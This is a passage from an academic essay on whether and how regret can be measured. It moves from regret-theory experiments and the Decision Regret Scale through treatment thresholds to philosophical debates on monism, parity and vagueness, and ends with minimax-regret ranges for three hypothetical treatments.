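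The first part of the method builds a scale of utility. In one version, the program searched for the amount that would make a student indifferent between two gambles on an event with a probability of one half. One gamble paid 20 euros if the event happened and 17 if it did not. The other paid the unknown amount if the event happened and 13 if it did not. The average answer was 28.50 euros. The program then replaced the 20 euros with the student's own answer and searched again, which gave an average of 36.60 euros. It repeated this process for five steps. Each increase had to make up for getting 13 euros instead of 17 if the event did not happen, so if regret theory holds, all the steps are equally large in utility.

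The second part uses these steps to measure $Q$. Suppose a student is indifferent between two gambles, where the first does one step better than the second with probability 3/4 and worse by some larger amount with probability 1/4. That larger amount must then count three times as much as one step. Under expected utility, it would have to be three steps long. In the version just described, it averaged only two steps, so missing out on two steps counted three times as much as missing out on one.

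Most students showed this pattern. By one measure of curvature, 37 of the 42 students analyzed in the first version were regret-averse, as were 41 of the 46 in the second. But the researchers measured $Q$, which mixes regret with rejoicing, so the choices do not show how much each contributed.

The method also described the group much better than the individual. The average curvature was similar in the two versions, but a student's curvature in one version barely predicted the same student's curvature in the other, with a correlation of 0.02. Bleichrodt and colleagues plausibly attribute this to measurement error, but scoring one patient's regret requires a measure that is reliable for individuals.

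The choices also may not reflect regret at all, since people who give too much weight to small probabilities would produce a similar pattern. To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked an extra question at even odds, where regret theory implies that the balancing amount is exactly one step. The average answer among the students they analysed was close to that, but they had already removed seven students whose answers to this question were too far off, and four more from the first version. With everyone included, the discrepancy was significant on one of two statistical tests in the first version and on neither in the second. The programme did not let students say they were indifferent, so it could not have detected incommensurability either.

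### Later tests of the theory

A more direct test is to change which outcomes of two gambles occur in the same state. Suppose the second gamble in the table above is rearranged to bring 3, 0 and 2 instead of 3, 2 and 0. It still offers the same chances of the same outcomes, so under expected utility the rearrangement makes no difference. But now the first and second gambles each beat the other by 1 in one state and tie in the third, so a regret-averse person who preferred the first should become indifferent. Economists call a response to such a rearrangement correlation sensitivity.

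Early experiments seemed to find the responses that regret theory predicts. In 1993 Chris Starmer and Sugden showed that event splitting could also explain nearly all of this evidence. People give an event more weight when an experimenter presents it as two smaller events, and the experiments had often split events in this way. The Barcelona study avoided the problem, and its students still appeared regret-averse.

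Recent work is less favourable. Much of it concerns salience theory, which holds that people pay most attention to the states where the outcomes differ most strikingly. Herweg and Müller (2019) show in *Regret Theory and Salience Theory* that salience theory is a special case of regret theory, so evidence about one bears on the other. In *Salience or event-splitting*, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025) re-examined two kinds of choice in which others had reported correlation sensitivity, and found no consistent sign of it once they controlled for event splitting.

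*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) found correlation sensitivity overall, but in the opposite direction from the one regret theory predicts, and a minority of participants accounted for it. This makes it risky to infer the strength of someone's regret from their choices, since the theory that connects the two seems to get the direction of a central effect wrong. The result is still consistent with people feeling regret and sometimes choosing so as to avoid it.

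### Asking people how much they regret

Medical researchers usually measure regret by asking patients about it. Their standard questionnaire is the Decision Regret Scale, which Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. Patients say how far they agree with five statements about a past decision: that it was right, that they regret it, that they would make it again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Each answer gets 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, with more points for answers that suggest more regret, and the score is the average. Mean scores are usually low, often between 10 and 20.

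Brehaut and colleagues tested the scale on four groups of patients. Answers to the five items were consistent with one another, with a reliability coefficient between 0.81 and 0.92 (the maximum is 1), and patients who had changed their decision scored higher than those who had not. These results are good reasons to think the scale measures something real about how patients view their decisions, but they do not show that a score of 40 means twice as much regret as a score of 20.

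Only one of the five statements mentions regret. Suppose a patient is sure that her decision was right and wise and that she would make it again, but the treatment did her a lot of harm. If she neither agrees nor disagrees that she regrets it, her points are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 50, and her score is 30. Another patient, with mild doubts and no view on whether the treatment harmed her, could get 25 points on four statements and 50 on the one about harm, also scoring 30. The two patients have quite different complaints but the same score, because the scale weights the five statements equally. Weighting them equally is a choice, much like choosing how to weigh years against independence.

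### From two ratings to a treatment threshold

*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) describes a method for measuring a doctor's regret before she decides whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. She rates, from 0 to 100, how much she would regret failing to give a treatment the patient needed, and how much she would regret giving one the patient did not need. Suppose her answers are 60 and 30.

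Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease. If the doctor treats, she will have something to regret only if the patient is healthy, so her expected regret is $30(1-p)$. If she does not treat, her expected regret is $60p$. The two are equal when

$$30(1-p)=60p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{30}{30+60}=\frac13.$$

She should treat if the probability of disease is above a third and hold back if it is below. In general, the threshold is the rating for needless treatment divided by the sum of the two ratings. A threshold of 10%, which *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* considers for referring dying patients to a hospice, means that missing a necessary referral is nine times worse than making a needless one. A doctor who would feel no regret over needless treatment has a threshold of zero and should treat everyone. Tsalatsanis and colleagues mistakenly put her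 threshold at 100%, which their own formula gives for a doctor who would feel no regret over a missed treatment.

Small differences in how doctors rate regret can change what they recommend. In one of the paper's examples, two imaginary doctors see a man with a 20% chance of prostate cancer. The first rates her regret at 50 for a missed biopsy and 10 for a needless one, so her threshold for recommending a biopsy is a cancer risk of about 17%. She recommends it. The second doctor's ratings are 70 and 60, so her threshold is 46% and she does not recommend it.

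The method is meant for cases like the three treatments. Tsalatsanis and colleagues observe that most treatments have several good and bad effects, and that weighing them all against each other is very hard, if not impossible. They ask instead for one overall judgement of regret. The mathematics that follows is the same as in an existing method based on expected utility, so their contribution is the way they get the numbers. They expect the method to suit choices between length and quality of life, but they had not yet tried it on real doctors or patients.

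### What a rating from 0 to 100 can support

Someone who answers 60 and 30 has told us which mistake she would regret more, but the threshold depends on the ratio of the ratings. Suppose each rating is ten times the square root of the strength of the regret. The scale still runs from 0 to 100 and still puts every regret in the right order. But her ratings now stand for strengths of 36 and 9, so the missed treatment is four times as bad instead of twice as bad, and the threshold falls to 20%. If the patient has a 25% chance of disease, the doctor should treat on this reading of her answers, but not if the ratings are taken at face value.

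We can't tell from her two answers which reading is right. We could ask whether she is indifferent between treating and not treating when the probability of disease is a third. If she says no, we can adjust her ratings until they fit. But then her attitude to risk, rather than the regret she feels, sets the scale, as it does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

Even a perfect measure of the feeling might be the wrong input to the formula. Tsalatsanis and colleagues define regret as a difference in utility, but they ask the doctor how strongly she would feel it. If she is like the average student in Barcelona, a loss twice as large may weigh three times as much with her. For losses of 2 and 1, the threshold is 33% if it is based on the losses themselves and 25% if it is based on how much they weigh with her. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* addresses this kind of problem by applying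 regret theory to the threshold. A doctor could sensibly minimize either expected loss or expected regret, but she has to know which one her ratings describe.

Comparing regret between people requires the further assumption that the top of the scale means the same amount of regret for everyone. The top is the most regret a person could feel, which may be much more for one person than for another. The threshold avoids this problem because it divides each doctor's ratings only by her own ratings, but studies that average the Decision Regret Scale over many patients do not. A randomised trial helps because patients who use the scale in unusual ways should end up in both groups in similar numbers. The trial can then give evidence that one group reports more regret, though the difference in points still has no fixed meaning.

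Suppose the patient with three treatments expects to rate her regret at 70 if she chooses A, 40 if she chooses B and 50 if she chooses C. If she can predict her feelings, which people often fail to do, the order of these ratings is enough for her to minimize her regret by choosing B. She doesn't need an exchange rate between years and independence. This is useful advice for someone who mainly wants to avoid regret. But her ratings are not regret scores as Savage defined them, because the best available option always has a score of zero and none of her ratings is zero.

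It also doesn't follow that B is the best treatment. Suppose a drug could remove all her regret. Her three ratings would be zero, but she would still lose seven years of life by choosing C instead of A, so the ratings would no longer measure her loss. A defender of the view can reply that only fitting regret counts. That rules out the drug, but regret is too strong or too weak only in relation to what was lost, so we need some idea of the size of the loss before we can judge whether the regret fits. If B and C are incommensurable, several different strengths of regret might fit equally well, and asking her to pick a number would not show which was correct.

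## Regret for what was lost even when the best option was chosen

If treatment B is best for the patient, her regret score for choosing it is zero. But with A she would have lived four years longer, and with C she would have had four more points of independence. Several philosophers think she can fittingly regret these losses without doubting that she chose well. On their view, regret concerns the particular good a person gave up, whether or not she could have done better overall.

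Bernard Williams argued in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency" that regret can make sense even after the right moral choice. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who can get his fleet to Troy only by sacrificing his daughter. Williams thought that even if Agamemnon is right to sail, he still has a duty to his daughter, and it makes sense for him to feel terrible about failing in it. Someone who gives up one of two conflicting beliefs as false has no reason to miss it, but a duty that loses to a stronger one does not turn out to have been a mistake.

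In *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, Kahn (2011) distinguishes outweighing a reason from cancelling it. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch. If the friend releases him from the promise, he no longer has that reason to go. If he misses lunch because he stops to help at a car accident, his reason to go is outweighed, but he still has it, and his friend eats alone.

Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should feel regret about a reason that was outweighed. That seems fair, because a reason can be outweighed without anyone missing out on anything. Someone may leave an umbrella at home because it is a bother to carry, and if the day stays dry, they have nothing to regret. So regret seems to require that the rejected option offered something the person did not get.

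### Stocker's argument for plural values

Michael Stocker built an argument on this requirement in his book *Plural and Conflicting Values*, and Thomas Hurka argued against it in a 1996 article, "Monism and Rational Regret". The Brown Electronic Article Review Service, an online forum, then published commentaries by Stocker and four other philosophers, and a reply from Hurka.

Johnson (1996), one of the commentators, introduces the problem with a puzzle. A woman takes the most pleasant holiday she can and regrets not having gone somewhere almost as pleasant. Choosing the less pleasant holiday would have been irrational, so she seems to regret not having done something irrational. It is hard to see how that regret could be rational.

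Stocker's solution is that the lesser option may have been better in its own way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who chose the greater of two goods can rationally regret the lesser one only if it offered something that the greater good lacks.
2. If both goods are of the same kind, the greater one is just more of the same, so it lacks nothing that the lesser one offered.
3. So if there is only one kind of good, such regret is never rational.
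4. Such regret is sometimes rational, so there is more than one kind of good.

The conclusion contradicts value monism, the view that only one basic thing, such as pleasure, makes anything good. Value pluralists think that several things do. In his commentary, Stocker (1996) limits the argument to rational regret about an option that the person could have taken and believes she was right to reject. A monist can still regret acting out of weakness of will, or regret that the best option wasn't better.

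### Five units for Ann and ten for Ben

Hurka rejects the second step. Suppose someone can give five units of pleasure to Ann or ten to Ben, and chooses Ben. Both goods are pleasure, but Ben's ten units do not include Ann's five, and Ann gets nothing. If the choice had been between giving Ben five units or ten, the larger amount would have included the smaller, and there would have been nothing to regret.

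Hurka (1996) explains in his reply that the same can happen within one life. A greater pleasure on Monday does not include a lesser one on Tuesday. The greater pleasure of eating bagels does not include the lesser pleasure of discussing philosophy, because the two feel different. Regret therefore requires only that the lost good be a distinct instance of something good.

This lets Hurka avoid an awkward consequence of Stocker's view. A philosopher who has written the best paper she could may still regret the one she did not write. Johnson points out that, by Stocker's reasoning, the two papers would have to be different kinds of good, and similar examples would divide goods into ever finer kinds. Stocker accepts much of this. He counts each person's happiness as a separate value, a position Hurka calls extreme pluralism.

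Hurka also says how much regret is fitting. As Hooker (1996) summarises it, we should divide our love between good things in proportion to how good they are. Before choosing, we should want both goods, but the greater one more. Afterwards, we should be pleased about the greater good and, to a lesser degree, regret the absence of the other. Brook (1996) agrees that such regret is rational but doubts that this rule explains regret in general. A fireman who cannot reach a child because of smoke rationally regrets it, although he did not choose between two goods.

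Hurka's regret has a size, but it is not a regret score. The score for giving the pleasure to Ben is

$$\max\{10,5\}-10=0,$$

while the fitting regret is proportional to 5. The table also applies both measures to the worse choice.

| Who gets the pleasure | Regret score | Hurka's regret is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Ben (10 units) | 0 | 5 |
| Ann (5 units) | 5 | 10 |

If the chosen good is worth $x$ and the forgone one $y$, the score is $y-x$ when that is positive and zero otherwise, while Hurka's regret depends on $y$ alone. Nobody can work out $y$ from the score. A score of zero could mean that Ann lost five units, that she lost nine, or that nobody lost anything. A hospital that recorded only regret scores would have no record of what its patients lost through its best decisions. Stocker and Hurka disagree about why regret over such a loss is fitting, but the score leaves out the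 loss on either account.

Proportional regret also needs a more demanding scale. Adding a constant to every utility leaves a regret score unchanged because the constant cancels, but it does not cancel in Hurka's measure. The patient who ranked C first was indifferent between B and a gamble that gave her C with probability 0.7 and A otherwise. On a scale where A is 0, B is 0.7 and C is 1, if she takes C she should feel no regret about A, although A offered her seven more years. Adding 1 to each utility leaves her preferences the same, but now her regret about A should be more than half as strong as her regret about B. To avoid this, Hurka needs a ratio scale, on which zero means none of the thing being measured, as with length. Pleasure may have such a zero, but a utility scale built from gambles does not.

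Hurka wrote that someone who picks one of ten possible holidays ought to regret the other nine, though not to excess. McIntyre (1996) finds it implausible that reason requires this. If the chosen holiday is worth 10 and each of the others is worth 8, regret in proportion to the others' total of 72 would outweigh the pleasure of the trip. But the traveller could have taken only one of the nine instead, so she has not lost their combined value. Hurka thinks there are other reasons to keep such regret small, and that it should weaken as the chance of having had the good becomes more remote.

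### What the lesser good had to offer

McIntyre's main objection is that a difference between two goods does not by itself give anyone a reason for regret. Suppose a woman correctly predicts that a novel by Edith Wharton will give her more pleasure than a book of Wharton's short stories. She reads the novel and regrets missing the pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. That pleasure would have felt different, but missing it makes sense only if she values what was different about it. A monist who values only pleasure needs to explain in what respect the stories would have been better, and has trouble doing so.

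Hurka replies that regret may not require the thought that anything would have been better. Before choosing, a person can have some desire for the outcome in which Ann gets her pleasure and Ben does not, because that outcome would be good. Afterwards, the person can feel some regret that it did not happen, even though they are more pleased with what did happen. If regret does require that something would have been better, Hurka adds, a monist can point out that the other outcome would have been better for Ann.

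The claim about Ann is the stronger reply. According to Richardson, regret requires that the actual situation seem worse given something the person values, and Williams also identified regret with a thought about how much better things could have been. For both, finding another outcome good is not enough. But someone who cares about Ann can truthfully think that she would have been better off.

McIntyre anticipated this reply and thinks it rests regret on "a kind of error". She argues that to regret the choice for Ann's sake, a person has to judge it while ignoring Ben. Hurka is not sure whether she is right, but he observes that pluralists would have the same problem. Someone who chose pleasure over knowledge, and regrets it because the alternative would have given her more knowledge, is also looking at only part of what matters. But neither person has to make an error. Someone can notice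 that an outcome was worse for Ann while knowing that it was better for Ben and better overall.

McIntyre's other counterexample is easier to answer. Someone eats two bagels and thinks that two were better than one, but still slightly regrets not stopping at one because she now feels too full. Eating two bagels includes eating one, so on Hurka's account there seems to be nothing to regret. But she also valued the comfort of having eaten only one, and the larger meal does not include that.

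Johnson asks why a monist should think that Ann's missing pleasure matters. If the rational thing is to produce as much pleasure as possible, the giver has done that. If the missing pleasure matters because Ann deserved it or is a friend, then justice or friendship is a second kind of good. Hurka answers that by "rational" he means only that an attitude is appropriate in itself, and that he doesn't assume the only rational concern is for the best total.

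This also solves Johnson's holiday puzzle, which depends on treating regret about the lost holiday as a wish to have chosen it. R. Jay Wallace, whose account Jules Holroyd discusses in *On regretting things I didn't do and couldn't have done*, separates regret about one aspect of what happened from "all-in" regret, which involves preferring on balance that things had gone differently. The traveller can regret what she missed without all-in regret about her choice.

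### Whether the values were plural after all

Stocker's main objection is that Hurka's theory is not really monist. They agree that a theory is monist if only the total amount of pleasure matters, no matter whose it is. Stocker thinks that on such a theory, someone who gave the ten units to Ben would have no ground for regret. If Ann's loss is a ground for regret, then it matters who gets the pleasure, and each person is a separate source of value. He thinks it is not enough that the lost pleasure is a different instance from the one gained. For example, he does not see how he could rationally regret watching *Fargo* at a cinema on 68th Street instead of one on 83rd Street if he would have enjoyed it in exactly the same way.

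Hurka can agree about the cinemas, because the two pleasures would have been alike in themselves. But he also allows regret for a lesser pleasure at a different time, and Stocker could fairly ask why a difference in time should matter if a difference in place does not.

Stocker also suspects that Hurka has hidden plural values in the rule that leads from goods to right actions. The simplest such rule is to produce as much good as possible. But a theorist could hold that pleasure is the only good and then adopt a rule under which parents give their child's pleasure more weight than a stranger's equal pleasure. Stocker calls this theory pluralist because it treats equal amounts of pleasure differently. If a theory counted as monist based only on its list of goods, we could make any theory monist by moving its other values into the rule.

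Hurka replies that a theory is monist if it gives a single explanation of what makes all good things good. Someone who cares how pleasure is distributed may simply value equality as well, which is a much smaller addition than treating each person's pleasure as a separate value. He argues more convincingly that the argument about distribution does not apply to his other examples. A person choosing between bagels and philosophy can follow the simplest rule and still regret the pleasure she gave up. If Stocker counts these pleasures as plural values just because the regret is rational, his thesis reduces to the tautology that any theory that allows regret must allow regret.

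Hurka has the stronger argument here. Stocker is right that the giver must care about Ann as well as about the total, but a monist can care about each instance of pleasure, and Hurka's rule of proportion requires this. The remaining dispute is mostly about how to count values. Hurka prefers a moderate pluralism, with perhaps five or twenty kinds of good, partly because it is simpler. Brook objects that a simpler theory may still be false. Hurka concedes this, but thinks that if two theories have all the same implications, the choice between them has little moral interest.

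Nobody in the exchange doubts that regret can be appropriate after the best choice, or that ten units for Ben is better than five for Ann. Appropriate regret is therefore poor evidence that two options are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream and chooses two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate, but who may still feel that nothing in the vanilla replaces the chocolate.

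If B was best for the patient, she may regret what she lost, and Hurka's idea of inclusion helps identify what that was. B gives her six of A's ten years, and more independence than A, so by turning down A she lost four years. By turning down C she lost four points of independence. Years and independence are different kinds of good, so she can regret both losses even on Stocker's argument.

### Chang's fourth relation

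So far the chooser knew which option was best. Regret is harder to understand when neither option is better and they are not equally good. Most philosophers have assumed that such options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that this assumption overlooks a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equally good. Chang thinks this is the same kind of mistake as believing that things can only be better or worse, and so concluding that two equally good things are incomparable.

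In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) explains the new relation by asking whether the difference in value between two options favours one of them and whether it is larger than zero.

| Relation | Favours one option | Larger than zero |
|---|---|---|
| One option is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Chang suggests that options are on a par when they have very different qualities but are roughly as good as each other overall. Lemon sorbet and apple pie, for example, may be on a par in taste. Neither tastes better, but the difference between them is not like that between two identical bowls of sorbet. Incomparable options, by contrast, have no difference in value, not even a difference of zero. Every such comparison is made in some respect, such as taste or goodness as a career.

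If Chang is right, parity cannot be a difference between two numbers, because any nonzero difference favours one option. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option a range of numbers does not help either. Suppose one option is better than another exactly when its whole range is higher, and they are on a par when their ranges overlap. Let treatments B and C be on a par, and suppose that an extra month with either is an improvement but never settles the choice between them. B with an extra month is better than B, so its whole range is above B's. It is still on a par with C, so the two ranges overlap, and C's range must extend above all of B's. The range for C with an extra month is above all of C's, so it is also above all of B's. C with an extra month would then be better than B, which contradicts the assumption that a month does not settle the choice.

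### From a bad sculptor to Michelangelo

Chang argues that options can be on a par. She first uses the small improvement argument to show that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. She answers the objection that people may just not know which option is better by arguing that they sometimes have authority over the answer. For example, someone who has tasted a cup of tea and a cup of coffee is usually the best judge of whether either tastes better to her.

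Next she has to show that some of these options are comparable. In her chaining argument, she compares Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity, supposing that neither is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative.

1. Imagine a row of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo. Each is slightly worse than the last in one respect, and the row ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad.
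2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative.
3. A small change in one respect cannot make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before.
4. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor next to Talentlessi, and with the one after that, and so on up to Michelangelo.

Mozart and Michelangelo are then comparable although none of the three usual relations holds between them, so they must be on a par.

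The third step is not always true, as Chang acknowledges. Suppose nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's, and we call a situation better only if someone gains and nobody loses. If two people's levels are 10 and 9 in one situation and 9 and 10 in another, the situations are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second situation to 10 makes it better than the first, so a small change has made the two situations comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where we can balance the relevant respects against each other.

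Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that small changes can also create a need for balancing where there was none. His example is careers that differ in salary and working conditions, but the three treatments also illustrate the point. Suppose we shorten A's gain from ten years to one. A is then worse than C in both years and independence, so we can compare them without weighing one against the other. If we add the years back one at a time, A becomes better than C in years once its gain exceeds three, but it is still worse in independence, so we have to weigh the two. Being able to compare the treatments before that point does not show that we can compare them after it.

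Chang could start the row further along, with A offering four years and an independence rating of 2. A would then offer one more year than C but seven fewer points, and many people would confidently prefer C. Boot would answer that this judgement already assumes that we can weigh years against independence, because we cannot ignore an extra year as we could an extra day. This reply seems too strict, since people do make lopsided trade-offs with confidence. But being able to settle lopsided cases does not guarantee that we can compare more evenly matched options.

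The chaining argument also resembles a well-known fallacy. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Chang replies that some sound arguments have the same form. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so 1, 2, 3 and so on are all natural numbers. She also suggests that "comparable" is not vague like "heap", because things do not seem to be more or less comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the chaining argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". *Parity and comparability* adds that the principle about small changes may beg the question, since it leaves little room for anything to be incomparable. The argument may strengthen the view of someone who already finds the principle obvious, but it gives someone who believes in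 incomparability little reason to change her mind.

### Regret after choosing between options on a par

Suppose treatments B and C are on a par and the patient takes B. She can fittingly regret the four points of independence that C would have given her, for the reasons Stocker and Hurka gave. She passed up nothing better, so she has no regret score to report. Chang's nonzero difference is not a suitable measure of her regret, because it would be the same if she had taken C, and a large difference would not mean that she had chosen badly.

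It is less clear whether she could have all-in regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. If that is right, the patient could come to prefer C on balance, and regret her choice, without being irrational. Another patient with the same history could just as rationally remain content with B, so facts about the two treatments would not determine which patient should feel regret.

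Chang thinks the patient can settle the choice herself. When the reasons for two options are on a par, she can commit to one of them, for instance by putting herself behind the value of more years with her family. On Chang's view, this commitment gives her a new reason, which may make B the option she has most reason to choose. Chang allows that she may also drift into an option because it is the easiest or would please her parents. Drifting is not irrational, but someone who drifted into a career might later regret never having stood behind it. She could regret choosing that way even if she thinks the other career would have been no better.

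The patient could also make B her best option by committing to it, and choosing B would then score zero. But if she had committed to C instead, choosing C would have scored zero, so the score doesn't show whether she committed to the right option. Chang adds that a person can withdraw a commitment at any time, so the patient might lose her reason for thinking B best without learning anything new about the treatments.

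Boot argues that parity gives no more guidance in a choice than incomparability does, because in both cases the reasons for the chosen option do not outweigh the reasons for the other. Similarly, regret about what was lost does not depend on whether B and C are on a par or incomparable. In either case, the patient who took B has four fewer points of independence than she could have had, and neither treatment was better overall.

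She could still make a definite mistake by ending up with plain B when she could have had B with an extra month, as in the money pump. If she takes C instead, she has not passed up anything better, even though the improved B was available.

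## The view that regret is a range or a list, not one number

We can tell that B is worse than B with an extra month without an exchange rate between years and independence, but whether B is worse than C depends on that rate. Someone who accepts both points can take the middle position that regret has a size only to the extent that the patient can compare the outcomes. If several exchange rates fit all her preferences, each gives a regret score, and we can report the range of those scores. Alternatively, we can list what she missed on each dimension without adding the items up.

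### Several utility functions at once

The patient who ranked treatment C first, B second and A last could not choose between B and a gamble on C or A when the probability of C was between 0.5 and 0.9. If A has a utility of 0 and C has a utility of 1, any utility for B from 0.5 to 0.9 fits her answers. Her regret score would then be between 0.1 and 0.5 for choosing B, and 1 for choosing A. We can't say exactly how much worse choosing A would be, but it would be at least twice as bad as choosing B.

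McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, study when incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. A person finds X at least as good as Y exactly when X has at least as much utility as Y under every function in the set. If X has more utility under one function and Y has more under another, she finds neither at least as good as the other. When there are finitely many outcomes, such a set exists for anyone whose preferences are transitive and satisfy suitable versions of the independence and continuity axioms. With infinitely many outcomes, the result can require further conditions.

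Each function in the set gives an option a regret score, and the range runs from the smallest of these scores to the largest. If the patient's preferences are complete, the functions differ only in their zero and unit, so fixing those reduces the range to a single number.

### If "better" is vague

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, reaches a similar view by starting from the meaning of words. A vague word such as "bald" can be made precise in several permissible ways, which philosophers call sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. If "better" is vague, "C is better than B" may be true on some sharpenings and false on others. The patient then definitely has a regret score, but it is unsettled what the score is. Someone who thinks she has gaps in her preferences instead would say there is no single score, though people holding either view could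 report the same range.

Broome's main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Suppose a fairly safe route is open on the first day, but he stays. On the second day only a more dangerous route is open, and he goes. Like the patient who lost a month by trading, he ends up with less than he could have had, though neither choice seems wrong. Broome notes that on every sharpening, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. So the student definitely made a mistake, although there may be no answer to which choice it was.

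The same is true of the size of his regret. Let $s$, $h$ and $d$ be the utilities of the safe journey, staying at home and the dangerous journey. On any sharpening, his regret for the first choice is at least $s-h$ and his regret for the second is at least $h-d$, so the total is at least

$$(s-h)+(h-d)=s-d,$$

which is always positive. Each choice on its own has a range that starts at zero, but the range for the two together starts above zero. Anyone who records only the two separate ranges will miss this. To add up regret over several choices, we have to do the whole sum under one utility function before moving to the next.

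Broome once argued that all incommensurability is vagueness of this kind. Suppose there is a stretch of salaries at which Raz's legal career is definitely neither better nor worse than the musical one, nor equally good. The top of that stretch would surely be fuzzy. At a salary in the fuzzy part, the musical career is definitely not better, but it is unsettled whether the legal one is better. Broome's collapsing principle rules this out. Under that principle, if A is definitely not better than B, and it is not definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better. So the top of the stretch could not be fuzzy, and Broome concluded that there is no such stretch.

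Elson's counterexample in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* compares groups of men by how many tall men they contain. Suppose one group has ten tall men, and a mixed group has ten tall men and one who is borderline tall. The first group definitely doesn't have more tall men than the mixed group, and it is unsettled whether the mixed group has more. The collapsing principle then implies that the mixed group definitely has more, so the borderline man is tall. But if we compare the mixed group with a group of eleven tall men, the principle implies that he is not tall.

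Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle has exceptions, and he gives more weight to another consideration. As the salary rises through the unsettled stretch, the legal career seems to come closer to being better than the musical one. Vagueness can explain this, because as the salary rises, the legal career stays better on every sharpening where it was already better and becomes better on some others. If the two careers were definitely incommensurable throughout the stretch, it is hard to see what would be changing. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, and that seems right. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, while *Incommensurability and Vagueness* offers a model of value that allows both vagueness and incommensurability.

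### The ranges for the three treatments

To work out ranges for treatments A, B and C, suppose that the patient's utility is a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on years and $1-w$ on independence. Then

$$U(A)=2+8w,\qquad U(B)=5+w,\qquad U(C)=9-6w.$$

C is best when $w$ is below one half, and A is best when it is above. The table gives the regret scores at three weights and the range over all weights from 0 to 1.

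| Treatment | Only independence counts ($w=0$) | Equal weights ($w=0.5$) | Only years count ($w=1$) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 7 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 to 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 to 7 |

No weight makes B the best option, but B has the smallest maximum regret, so someone who knew nothing about the patient's weights and followed minimax regret would choose it.

We need a convention to compare the sizes of regret under different weights, because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary. Here the weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale by giving two outcomes the same utilities under every choice of weights. Ten extra years with an independence rating of 10 has a utility of 10, and no extra years with a rating of 0 has a utility of 0.

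The columns for $w=0$ and $w=1$ also give the list. B falls four points short of the best independence rating and four years short of the longest life. The list needs no weights, but it compares B with ten years at an independence rating of 9, which no treatment offered. The range avoids this by comparing B only with available treatments. At equal weights, B falls short by only 0.5, because each alternative that gains on one dimension loses on the other.

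B falls short by at least 0.5 under every weight because a coin toss between A and C would give the patient, on average, 6.5 extra years and an independence rating of 5.5, half a unit more than B on both dimensions. A patient who cares only about weighted sums should therefore prefer the coin toss to B. But many people would rather have B for certain than risk getting only two points of independence or three extra years.

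Such a patient could be using a rule that gives extra weight to whichever dimension comes out lower. If she gives the lower of a treatment's two numbers a weight of 0.7 and the higher 0.3, B scores 5.3, C 4.8 and A 4.4. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) uses rules of this kind partly because they can select good compromises that no weighted sum can. If we allow such rules, B's range starts at zero instead of the 0.5 in the table, which assumes that every admissible utility function is a weighted sum.

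### Whether to choose by the worst regret

Minimax regret makes most sense when the patient has a definite weight that the doctor doesn't know. If the doctor chooses A and the patient turns out to care only about independence, the patient loses 7. With B, the patient can lose at most 4. Giving up 0.5 to avoid a possible loss of 7 is reasonable insurance.

If she has no definite weight, it is less clear what she would be insuring against, because there is no hidden fact that could make A a disaster. And if all the sharpenings of "better" are weighted sums, B is definitely not the best treatment, because either A or C beats it on every sharpening. By following the rule, she would choose a treatment that definitely falls short to avoid one that falls short on only some sharpenings. A defender could reply that each weight stands for a reasonable complaint she might later make, and that it is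 better to keep the largest complaint small. I think this is a possible policy, but the argument for it differs from the argument about ignorance.

The recommendation also depends on the limits of the set of weights. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible for the patient, the worst regrets are 1.4 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.4 for C, so the rule still chooses B. If only weights from 0.45 to 0.55 are admissible, the worst regrets are 0.7, 0.85 and 0.7, and B becomes the rule's last choice. A patient who can't name her exchange rate may find it just as hard to say whether 0.42 is an admissible weight.

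### Asking questions that narrow the range

If the range is wide because a doctor or a computer knows too little about the patient, either can ask her questions. Craig Boutilier and several colleagues developed programs that do this. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) explains the method. The program keeps a set of utility functions the user might have and applies minimax regret, with these functions in place of the states. If the worst regret of the option it would recommend is too large, it asks another question.

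With the three treatments, it is enough to ask the patient whether she prefers A or C, because the one she prefers has no regret. If she prefers A, her $w$ is above one half. Asking her about B and C would be less useful, because if she preferred C we would know only that $w$ is below 4/7, and choosing C could still leave her with a regret of up to 1.

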